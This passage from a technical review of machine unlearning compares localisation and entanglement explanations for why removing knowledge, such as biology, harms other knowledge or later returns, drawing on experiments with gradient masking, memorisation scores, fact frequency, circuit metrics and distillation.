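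The table gives the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less computation. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one. This happened because the filtered models used the saved computation on other subjects. The last column shows how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to match the ordinary model's loss on biology.

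| Model | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Masking, then deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

A model unlearned with RMU after ordinary training needed only 50 steps to relearn biology. Masking and deletion, by contrast, removed biology about as durably as never training on it. Part of this durability might come from general damage, since the masked model was slightly worse on general knowledge. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was as poor as the masked model's. In this comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one.

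Masking harmed the model's knowledge of adjacent subjects much more than the weak filter did, although both methods targeted only the biology articles. Absorption is a likely reason, because biology knowledge learned from medical articles would also have collected in the weights that Shilov and colleagues deleted.

### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues used masking only to change how their six models learned, and kept the biology weights in place. The models have the same architecture as the one Shilov and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. Each trained normally and then with masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its steps. Applying masking at random throughout training would have produced a less even range of entanglement, because absorption can separate the subjects substantially even when few steps use masking.

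Biology articles, about 3.7% of the training text, form the forget set. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment form the adjacent set, and everything else is the retain set. The unlearning methods were given no information about the masking and did not train on adjacent articles.

Before unlearning, they checked that masking had separated the subjects. They compared 1,024 text blocks from each of two sets using the entanglement score, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance. On all three measures, biology moved further from both the retain set and the adjacent set as masking increased. The largest change came between the 40% and 60% models, which splits the six models into a more entangled group (0%, 20% and 40%) and a less entangled one (60%, 80% and 100%).

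The separation between the retain and adjacent sets served as a control. Masking treated these two sets alike, so their separation should have stayed roughly constant. It also grew, but three to four times less on a logarithmic scale than the separation between biology and the retain set. On that scale, if a measure of the biology-retain separation had risen eightfold, a control that changed three times less would have doubled.

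Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption here as well. If the adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology, masking would change their representations more than those of articles about, say, history. This would also explain why biology moved only about two-thirds as far from the adjacent set as from the retain set. Still, the control moved too, which shows that masking changed more than the relation between biology and everything else.

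### Damage at the same level of forgetting

The next table compares the ordinarily trained model with the less entangled group when the forget loss had risen by 0.4. A ratio of 4 means the ordinary model's loss on the other knowledge rose four times as much.

| Method | Retained knowledge | Adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 | About 4 |
| WDR | About 1.3, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
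| RMU | About 4 | No clear ordering |

The result was clearest with WGA, where the ordinary model had the highest retain cost at every level of forgetting. The six curves formed the same two groups as the separation measures, so retain cost fell where measured separation rose, rather than evenly with the amount of masking. If retain cost were unrelated to masking, the three most heavily masked models would have the three lowest retain costs by chance one time in 20.

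Measured by the same ratio, the less entangled models also lost less adjacent knowledge, in both medicine and chemistry. This strengthens the result because WGA trains on the retain set as it unlearns, which could repair some of the damage there, but it does nothing to protect medicine or chemistry.

The effect under WDR is much weaker, and it is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. WDR never uses the forget set, so some of its damage probably comes from changing weights that have little to do with biology. Separating biology from other subjects wouldn't prevent that damage.

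The ratio for RMU is large, but the pattern is less regular. The 20% model did about as well as the less entangled group, although it belongs to the more entangled group by the separation measures. Wybitul and colleagues tried only four learning rates for RMU, each eight times the last, so the best rate for some models may lie between two of them. On adjacent knowledge, the RMU curves largely overlapped. The researchers conclude only that they could not detect an ordering among such small losses.

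### Localisation changed along with entanglement

Masking was designed to localise knowledge. In the 100% model, training on the biology articles updated only the biology weights, apart from any effect of the shared optimiser. In the 40% model, it updated the whole network for the first 60% of training and only the biology weights after that. More masking should therefore concentrate more of the biology knowledge in a small set of weights, though Wybitul and colleagues did not measure this. A supporter of the localisation explanation could argue that unlearning did less damage because fewer weights had to change.

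This disagreement is partly about how to define entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues count shared parameters as a form of entanglement, so moving biology into weights that other subjects hardly use reduces entanglement by definition. But concentration could also matter separately from sharing, and the two effects can't be distinguished using the six models.

Concentration alone may not help. In the earlier two-weight calculation, removing knowledge that was separate from the retained knowledge did not harm the retained knowledge, whether the removed knowledge was localised or spread out. That calculation used plain gradient ascent, but Wybitul and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so all weights move by similar amounts, at least in the first few steps.

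With such an optimiser, concentration could even be a disadvantage. Suppose two forget gradients both have length 1, but one is spread evenly over 100 weights, at 0.1 each, and the other lies almost entirely in one weight. If every weight moves by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the forget loss, the loss rises by $10\eta$ in the first case and by about $\eta$ in the second. Achieving the same forgetting in the concentrated case then takes steps about ten times larger, which also move the other 99 weights further.

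Knowledge can also be localised without being separate. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to a small region of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting that region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the rest of the network had evidently come to depend on it. After the model was briefly fine-tuned on web text and retrained on two virology examples, its loss was 0.18 above the original value on virology but only 0.03 above on web text.

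Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found the same kind of dependence. They trained a model on children's stories, some of which appeared 128 times. The repeated stories updated one group of neurons and all other stories updated a second group, but both groups were active on every story. Removing the first group made the model worse at predicting new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues call this process co-adaptation. The second group learns while the first is contributing to the output, so it comes to rely on that contribution.

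Selective gradient masking localises biology knowledge through masked updates on biology articles. It also sets the biology weights to zero on a tenth of the other text, which counteracts co-adaptation by reducing the network's dependence on those weights. Wybitul and colleagues always used the two steps together.

### Differences in how well the models knew biology

Masking may also have left some models with less knowledge of biology before unlearning began. Under Shilov and colleagues' standard settings, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before they deleted any weights. The 100% model uses the same number of reserved weights and the same routing, so it probably began unlearning with a much higher biology loss than the ordinary model.

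That inference is uncertain because the two groups report different training settings. Shilov and colleagues list a batch size of 512, while Wybitul and colleagues list 16 for the same number of steps. If the batch size were really 16, training would have used about 159 million tokens, far fewer than the dataset's 3.7 billion, so 16 may be the batch size on each of several processors. Wybitul and colleagues say the models' losses differed before unlearning but don't give the values.

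Measuring each model's forgetting from its own starting loss corrects for the different starting points on the graph, but equal rises in loss may not require equal amounts of change. A rise of 0.4 lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.335, or from 0.1 to 0.067. The second fall is only a fifth as large, and a model that knows little biology has more tokens with low probabilities. Gradient ascent acts most strongly on such tokens, and the version of WGA that Wybitul and colleagues used corrects this only slightly. The 100% model might therefore have reached the 0.4 mark with less change even if it was no less entangled.

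The difference could also have the opposite effect. Once a model has lost most of its biology knowledge, any further rise in the forget loss has to come from damage to general language, which would raise the retain cost. Reporting the starting losses would show how serious the problem is, but only comparing models with equal starting losses would remove it.

### What the separation measures miss

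Wybitul and colleagues measured separation only in the final layer, averaged over whole blocks of text. RMU changes MLP weights in layers 5 to 7 of a 16-layer network, and nobody measured how separate the subjects were there. This could be why the 20% model looks entangled on the measures but behaves like a less entangled model under RMU.

Final-layer averages can also move apart while most of the network remains shared. For example, if the biology weights add one fixed vector to the final layer whenever the text is about biology, the average biology vector moves away from the others, and all three measures should show more separation. But the model could still use the same features for infection, cells and evolution in every subject. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare the gradients of the two sets, or measure separation at several layers after removing the difference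 in means.

Another limitation is that there is only one model for each amount of masking. The five random seeds apply only to the unlearning runs, so the error bars show how much results vary when unlearning is repeated on the same model, not how much they would vary across newly trained models. The good RMU result for the 20% model could therefore be an accident of training.

### What the design rules out

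Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They altered the training procedure, which may have changed other properties of the models too. This caveat fits the evidence better than their abstract, where they call the result direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of the damage.

The experiment rules out the main alternative explanations from earlier work. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the forget sets with higher entanglement scores also contained less typical images. In this experiment, every model had to forget the same biology articles and keep the same other articles, so differences between the articles can't explain the results. The researchers also tried the same unlearning methods and settings on every model, so a better method can't explain the results either.

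The remaining difference is between the trained models, and under WGA it changed the damage to retained knowledge by a factor of four. The difficulty of unlearning therefore depends on how a model learned the material, not only on the resemblance between biology and medicine or the quality of the method. Shared structure is the most plausible reason, because the models fall into the same two groups on the WGA curves as on the separation measures. But concentrated storage and weaker initial knowledge of biology could produce a similar pattern.

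### A comparison that would separate the two causes

Because masking has two parts, it might be possible to vary localisation and entanglement independently by training four kinds of model on the same articles.

| | Other subjects depend little on the biology weights | Other subjects depend heavily on the biology weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology in few weights | Masking as usual | Masked updates for biology, with the biology weights always active on other text |
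| Biology in many weights | Masking as usual, with ten times as many biology weights scattered through the network | Ordinary training |

The model at the top right is co-adapted by design. Biology articles still update only a few of its weights, but the rest of the network never learns to work without those weights. If entanglement causes the damage, unlearning should do a lot of damage to this model despite its concentrated storage, and little damage to either model in the left column. If concentrated storage is what limits the damage, unlearning should do little damage to either model in the top row.

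Deleting the biology weights from copies of the models would show whether the training had worked. A large rise in biology loss would indicate localisation, and a large rise in retain loss would indicate that other subjects depended on the same weights. Each kind of model would need several training runs, and all the models should know biology equally well before unlearning. One could stop training each model at the same biology loss, much as Shilov and colleagues matched their models on general knowledge.

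Looser masking would also help make the models equal. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more weights and let biology articles update the embeddings and the MLP output weights, the compute penalty on biology before deletion fell from 85% to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%.

One could run a partial test with less compute by repeating the unlearning runs on the six existing models with the biology weights frozen. The methods could then not change the weights where masking had concentrated the knowledge. If the heavily masked models still had a lower retain cost, direct access to a small set of biology weights could not fully explain it. If their advantage disappeared, the result would be ambiguous, because those weights might have helped by being few or by being separate from everything else.

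## Why do some facts persist or return after unlearning?

The experiment with the six Wikipedia models measured how much other knowledge a model loses when it forgets biology as a whole. It doesn't explain why the same procedure removes one fact but leaves another from the same forget set, or why a fact that seems to be gone comes back. Localisation might explain why some facts persist, since an update that erases a compactly stored fact could fail to erase one spread over many weights. A fact entangled with retained knowledge might return when later training strengthens the features they share. But there are simpler explanations, such as how often the fact appeared in the training data.

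### Memorised images

Besides their entanglement experiment, Zhao and colleagues sorted images by how strongly a classifier had memorised them. The memorisation score of training example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ is the chance that a model trained on all the data gives the example its training label, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the same chance for a model trained on everything except this example. Suppose 98% of models label an ordinary photograph of a truck correctly when it is in the training data, and 97% do when it isn't. The photograph's score is $0.98 - 0.97 = 0.01$. If a photograph of a truck is mislabelled as a frog, 95% of models might give the wrong label after training on it and only 5% without training on it, for a score of 0.90.

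The researchers built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, using the images with the lowest memorisation scores, those with scores nearest 0.5 and those with the highest. For most unlearning methods, the tug-of-war score fell as memorisation rose. This is partly true by definition, since the original model already behaves like a retrained one on weakly memorised images but not on strongly memorised ones.

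The two relabelling methods, SalUn and random labels, showed the opposite trend. They lower accuracy on the forget set more than other methods do. This is appropriate for strongly memorised images, because a retrained model also gets those wrong, but it goes too far on weakly memorised ones, which a retrained model still gets right.

The order of difficulty therefore depends on the goal. If the aim were full removal, the weakly memorised images could be the hardest. Several methods left accuracy on them very high, because the retained images are enough to classify them. Zhao and colleagues also used SalUn to unlearn three groups of images in turn, starting with the least memorised. Accuracy on that group fell at first, then recovered while the method was unlearning the other two. A network that still recognises thousands of similar trucks is likely to recognise one more, even after unlearning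 it. This is a form of entanglement with the retain set, although it makes the image itself hard to forget rather than reducing accuracy on other images.

The entanglement score does not explain why most methods did worst on the most memorised images. On CIFAR-10, that set had the lowest score, 14,737, while the moderately memorised set had the highest, 32,786. The scores followed the same order on CIFAR-100. Memorisation therefore seems to be a separate cause of difficulty. Nobody checked where the network stores memorised images, so the result supports neither localisation nor entanglement.

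Grouping images by memorisation still helps in practice. Zhao and colleagues built a forget set with 1,000 images from each of three levels of memorisation. Removing the levels one after another, rather than all at once, raised the score of plain fine-tuning from 0.849 to 0.937. Splitting the images into three random groups instead lowered it to 0.712, so the benefit came from grouping by memorisation and not from working in smaller batches. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised images alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the most memorised.

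### Facts that appear often in the training data

The memorisation score can miss facts that are repeated across documents. If ten documents name someone's employer, removing any one of them from the training data barely changes the model's answer, so each document gets a score near zero. Yet the fact may be very hard to remove completely from the model. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tests whether repetition makes facts harder to unlearn.

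They trained four language models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. For about a sixth of the people, the biographies appeared ten times as often as for the rest, in varied wording. After training and before unlearning, the models correctly answered roughly 80% of held-out questions about each group.

The researchers then unlearned one attribute at a time, using only questions and answers. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn employers in the smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% at a similar pace for both groups. But when they gave the model the beginning of a biography to continue, accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher for the frequent group. Repetition had made the facts more likely to persist in a format that wasn't used for unlearning.

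The pattern held for all four model sizes and for SimNPO, but not for training the models to answer "I don't know". With that method, accuracy on biographies never fell below 98% for either group, so the models had learned a new reply to the questions and forgotten almost nothing. With gradient ascent, larger models also kept more of the biographies but did just as badly on the questions.

A second experiment used real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. Krishnan and colleagues collected questions about capital cities, book authors and miscellaneous facts from Wikipedia, and counted how often the two halves of each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They then unlearned either 100 common facts or 100 rare ones, using facts of middling frequency as the retain set. The typical common fact appeared at least 100 times as often as the typical rare one. When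 unlearning reduced general ability by the same amount, the model could usually still answer more rephrased questions about the common facts than about the rare ones. Even where it could no longer answer questions about the common facts, it could judge whether a stated answer was true almost as well as before.

Common real facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency. A famous capital, for example, is also connected to far more of what a model knows. The invented people avoid this problem because their attributes were random. The frequent and infrequent groups had the same kind of relation to the retained people and differed only in how often their facts were repeated, which is good evidence that frequency itself matters.

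Repeating a fact in varied wording might lead a model to store it in several places, as the localisation explanation would suggest, or it might strengthen a single stored copy. Krishnan and colleagues tested only the models' outputs, so both remain possible. For now, frequency is a competing explanation to localisation and entanglement, and is not evidence for either.

### Predicting difficulty from circuits

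A property of the training data can't show what happens inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard each fact is to unlearn by examining the circuit that produces it. Their method has four steps.

1. For each example in the forget set, they extract a circuit from the original model. An edge connects an earlier component $u$ to a later component $v$, and its importance is approximately
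$$\Delta_u \times \bar g_v.$$
Here $\Delta_u$ is the change in the earlier component's activation when an altered input replaces the original. The other factor, $\bar g_v$, is the gradient of the model's output, for example the probability of the answer, with respect to the later component's activation. It is an average over inputs that blend gradually from the original to the altered version. The circuit consists of the important edges.
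2. They run unlearning with different selections of examples and search for a small group whose loss ends up high, which makes it easy to forget, and another whose loss stays low. They repeat this with five random seeds and keep only the examples that turn up every time.
3. They extract one circuit for the easy group and one for the hard group, again from the original model.
4. They compare each example's circuit with these two reference circuits. If $s_E$ is its similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ its similarity to the hard one, then
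$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}.$$

An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one has a difficulty of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33. The score runs from 0 for an exact match with the easy circuit to 1 for an exact match with the hard one.

To test the score, Cheng and colleagues used it to choose new forget sets from TOFU and applied four unlearning methods to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives averages over the methods. "Forgetting" is 100 minus a measure of how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

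| Forget set | Forgetting | Retained knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| TOFU's own | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 |

The hard set scored 14.1 points lower on forgetting than TOFU's own forget set, and the easy set scored 3.3 points higher. The score is therefore much better at identifying resistant facts than easy ones. Unlearning the hard set also damaged slightly more of the knowledge the models were meant to keep, although they forgot less of the set itself. This difference in retained knowledge was much larger on a film-recommendation task, where a GPT-2 model scored 53.3 for retained knowledge after unlearning the hard set and 80.9 after unlearning the easy one.

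It is less clear whether the score predicts difficulty in advance. Finding the two reference groups requires running unlearning repeatedly to see which examples are hard to unlearn. Cheng and colleagues don't mention excluding those examples from the hard set, and if they were included, the result is partly guaranteed. They compared whole sets chosen by the score, but did not report how well it predicts the outcome for an individual fact. They also gave only one starting value for forgetting. If the model was already better at producing the answers in the hard set, the score may partly be measuring memorisation.

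A comparison with a rival score adds to the doubt. That score rates a fact as hard to unlearn if slightly perturbing the weights barely changes the fact's probability. Across TOFU, its correlation with the circuit score was −0.27, so facts rated hard by one score tend, if anything, to be rated easy by the other. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture different things, but they did not test which predicts unlearning better.

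The circuits differed mainly in depth. Easy facts tended to rely more on connections among the early MLP layers, while hard facts tended to rely more on late layers and on direct connections to the output. A connection from the third MLP layer to the seventh appeared in 47% of circuits for easy facts and 23% of those for hard facts. A connection from the tenth MLP layer straight to the output appeared in 20% and 36% respectively. The two groups of circuits still overlapped a great deal.

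Easy circuits also reused a small number of edges heavily, while hard circuits used a wider variety. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that hard facts are spread across the network and entangled with other knowledge. But a group of facts can use a wide variety of edges without any single fact being spread out. If ten facts each depended on a different single edge, the group would use ten edges although each fact was perfectly localised. Showing that hard facts are spread out would require comparing the sizes of individual circuits, and testing for entanglement would require comparing the circuits of hard facts with those of retained facts.

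The difference in depth gives localisation some support, since it suggests that a fact's position in the network is related to how hard it is to unlearn. Unlearning the hard sets also reduces performance on the retain set more, which fits entanglement. Both findings are weak support, because the hard facts may simply be better memorised.

### Facts linked to other forgotten facts

A fact may also resist unlearning because of its connections to other facts in the forget set. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, call these connections entanglement, a term this report has so far used for links between the knowledge a model should forget and the knowledge it should keep. A fact about Harry Potter may be linked to a hundred other facts about Harry Potter, all of which the model is supposed to lose, and share nothing with the knowledge it should keep. The paper's experiment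 therefore doesn't test whether entanglement in this report's sense damages retained knowledge.

They built one graph from the seven Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on people who served as US senators between 2000 and 2010. Each graph connects names and other items that appear together in the text. A prompt's score is

$$\sum_{n} \text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

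where the sum covers the items that the prompt mentions, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often it mentions item $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest of the domain's central figures. A prompt that mentions Harry once, along with someone two links away from any central figure, scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

Four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, answered 1,200 prompts in each domain before and after unlearning. One of the two unlearning methods, known as WHP, trains the model to continue forget-set text with generic alternatives. The other combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's output on retained text. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's score and how much correct information the model produced.

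| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The sign changed after gradient ascent in all eight combinations of model and domain. Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides the answers but leaves the route to them intact, so well-connected facts still leak more. They suggest that gradient ascent damages the parameters that connected facts share. Removing one fact therefore also harms the facts linked to it, and a fact with many links is harmed repeatedly.

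If this is right, connections within the forget set can help unlearning, while connections to the retain set hinder it. How hard a fact is to remove would also depend on the method, because the same links that hinder one method help another. The effect is modest, however, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation between prompts.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to change the score, and they argue from the results that the relationship is causal. When they raised the score of 100 low-scoring prompts in each domain, correct recall after WHP rose from 0.11 to 0.69, while recall after gradient ascent fell from 0.13 to 0.04. When they lowered the score of 100 high-scoring prompts, recall after WHP fell from 0.74 to 0.12, while recall after gradient ascent rose from 0.37 to 0.62.

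These are large shifts, but the rewriting also added details to the prompts. One prompt originally said that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends, and the rewritten version named the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. A model can repeat such details without recalling anything. The judges were also language models, and the instructions that Shah and colleagues print for them include the response but neither the prompt nor the correct answer, so a judge could have counted repeated details as recall. The test shows that wording matters a great deal, but it doesn't change how the model stores any fact.

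Some of the figures also conflict with the negative correlation. Before the rewriting, high-scoring prompts produced more correct recall than low-scoring ones even after gradient ascent (0.37 compared with 0.13). Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores of the four styles tested, but they drew out more correct facts than plain questions in every model unlearned with gradient ascent, by 5 to 17 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found the negative correlation within each style of prompt, so style may explain part of the conflict, but the pattern is less consistent than the change of sign suggests.

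The graphs come from text, and nobody examined the models' weights or representations, so the finding supports neither localisation nor entanglement with retained knowledge. It is still a reason to measure links within the forget set separately from links to the retain set, because a single entanglement score would mix two influences that may work in opposite directions.

### The same outputs from different weights

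When knowledge returns after unlearning, some of it must have remained in the model even though the model had stopped producing it. Relearning tests in LACUNA and on Guo and colleagues' athletes gave only ambiguous evidence that well-placed updates last longer. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether any method that works on a model's outputs can prevent the return. They are a different team from the one that trained knowledge into chosen value vectors.

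The researchers tested unlearning under ideal conditions. In one experiment, the original model had learned English and Korean in equal amounts, and Korean was the forget set. A second model had learned only English. The researchers trained the original model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a new network with random weights to do the same. Training one network to imitate another is called distillation.

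They then trained all three models on Korean. The original model relearned it quickly, but the fresh network took about as long as the model that had never seen Korean. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the forget set and addition and subtraction as the retain set, gave the same result.

Before the relearning test, these models' outputs barely differed, so the original model's head start must have come from its weights. Its retained skills can't explain the head start, because the model that had never seen the forget set had the same skills.

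In practice, nobody has a model trained on perfectly filtered data to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned the original model using gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible, then distilled the result into a fresh network. The fresh network always relearned the forgotten material more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation gave less protection when the initial unlearning had gone badly. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left accuracy at 62% on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method, and the network distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less.

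Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts afresh. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower and the repair longer. For Korean, the resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and merely shrinking all the weights could also work. At its strongest, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation.

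The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a standard pretrained model. When used to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little data, since they used only 0.015% as much as its original training did.

These results support the idea that forgotten knowledge returns because a remnant survives in the weights, which is one part of the localisation explanation. They don't support the idea that the remnant occupies a small set of weights, because the method damages every weight in the same way and needs no information about where the knowledge was. If Korean had been confined to a few weights, resetting only those should have worked as well, but the experiments didn't test this. They also provide little evidence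 about entanglement, because they didn't vary how much structure the two kinds of knowledge shared.

### Reading the remnant from the weights

In a large model, researchers have to infer what remains of an unlearned fact from how quickly the model relearns it. Kodama and colleagues can inspect what remains directly in their small clause-detecting networks, because the weights from a clause's variables to each neuron show how the network encodes that clause. They removed one or two clauses with gradient ascent, task vectors or distillation into a fresh network, and then trained each network on the remaining clauses alone.

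The table shows how far the stored pattern had moved after unlearning, on a scale where 0 means the same direction as before and 1 means no resemblance. It covers clause-detecting neurons in networks whose clauses share no variables. The other columns show how often the network regained the removed clause, meaning it detected at least 80% of the cases, within 60 passes through the data.

| Method | Change in pattern | Clause returned, separate variables | Clause returned, shared variables |
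|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 83% |
| Task vectors | 0.004 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | 6% |

The pattern for the removed clause remained in the weights after gradient ascent and task vectors. The measure compares only directions, so it would not detect a pattern that had shrunk evenly, but the plotted weights also look very close to the originals. A slight change stopped the network from responding to the clause, and further training on other clauses often reversed that change. Distillation produced a completely different pattern, and the clause almost never returned. Even training on all the clauses, including the removed one, did not restore it, perhaps because the new arrangement had little room for another clause.

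Kodama and colleagues also found that nearly all of the weights' movement during this further training lay along the line of the original unlearning step. The share was above 0.9 in most conditions, averaged over networks whose clauses had four to eight variables. A random direction would give about 0.42 for a clause with four variables, and less for a longer one. They conclude that training on other clauses tends to restore the original encoding.

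This may have a less interesting explanation. A clause's variables all play the same role, so almost any training should raise or lower their weights together. Unlearning and later training would then move the weights along the same line even if the network kept no trace of the earlier pattern. With gradient ascent and shared variables, where the variables' roles are less alike, the share for the clauses that had not been removed was often only 0.7 to 0.8. The return of the clause is solid evidence that knowledge remained, but the direction of movement adds less evidence than it seems to.

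The last two columns are relevant to entanglement. Removed clauses returned more often, and sooner, when they shared variables with the retained ones. Among the networks that recovered after task vectors, the median recovery time was 14 passes with separate variables and 6 with shared ones. This is consistent with training on retained knowledge rebuilding features that the forgotten knowledge also used. However, the researchers tuned the unlearning methods on networks with separate variables, so the methods may have removed shared clauses less thoroughly. Clauses can also return without sharing variables. The training examples switch on some extra variables at random, so training on other clauses can change a removed clause's weights even when they share no variables.

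The small networks therefore give some support to both explanations. The pattern's survival fits the localisation account of why knowledge returns, and the effect of shared variables fits entanglement. But all three methods could change the whole network, so neither result shows that an update confined to the right weights would have lasted. This would be easy to test in these networks, because the weights that encode each clause are easy to identify.
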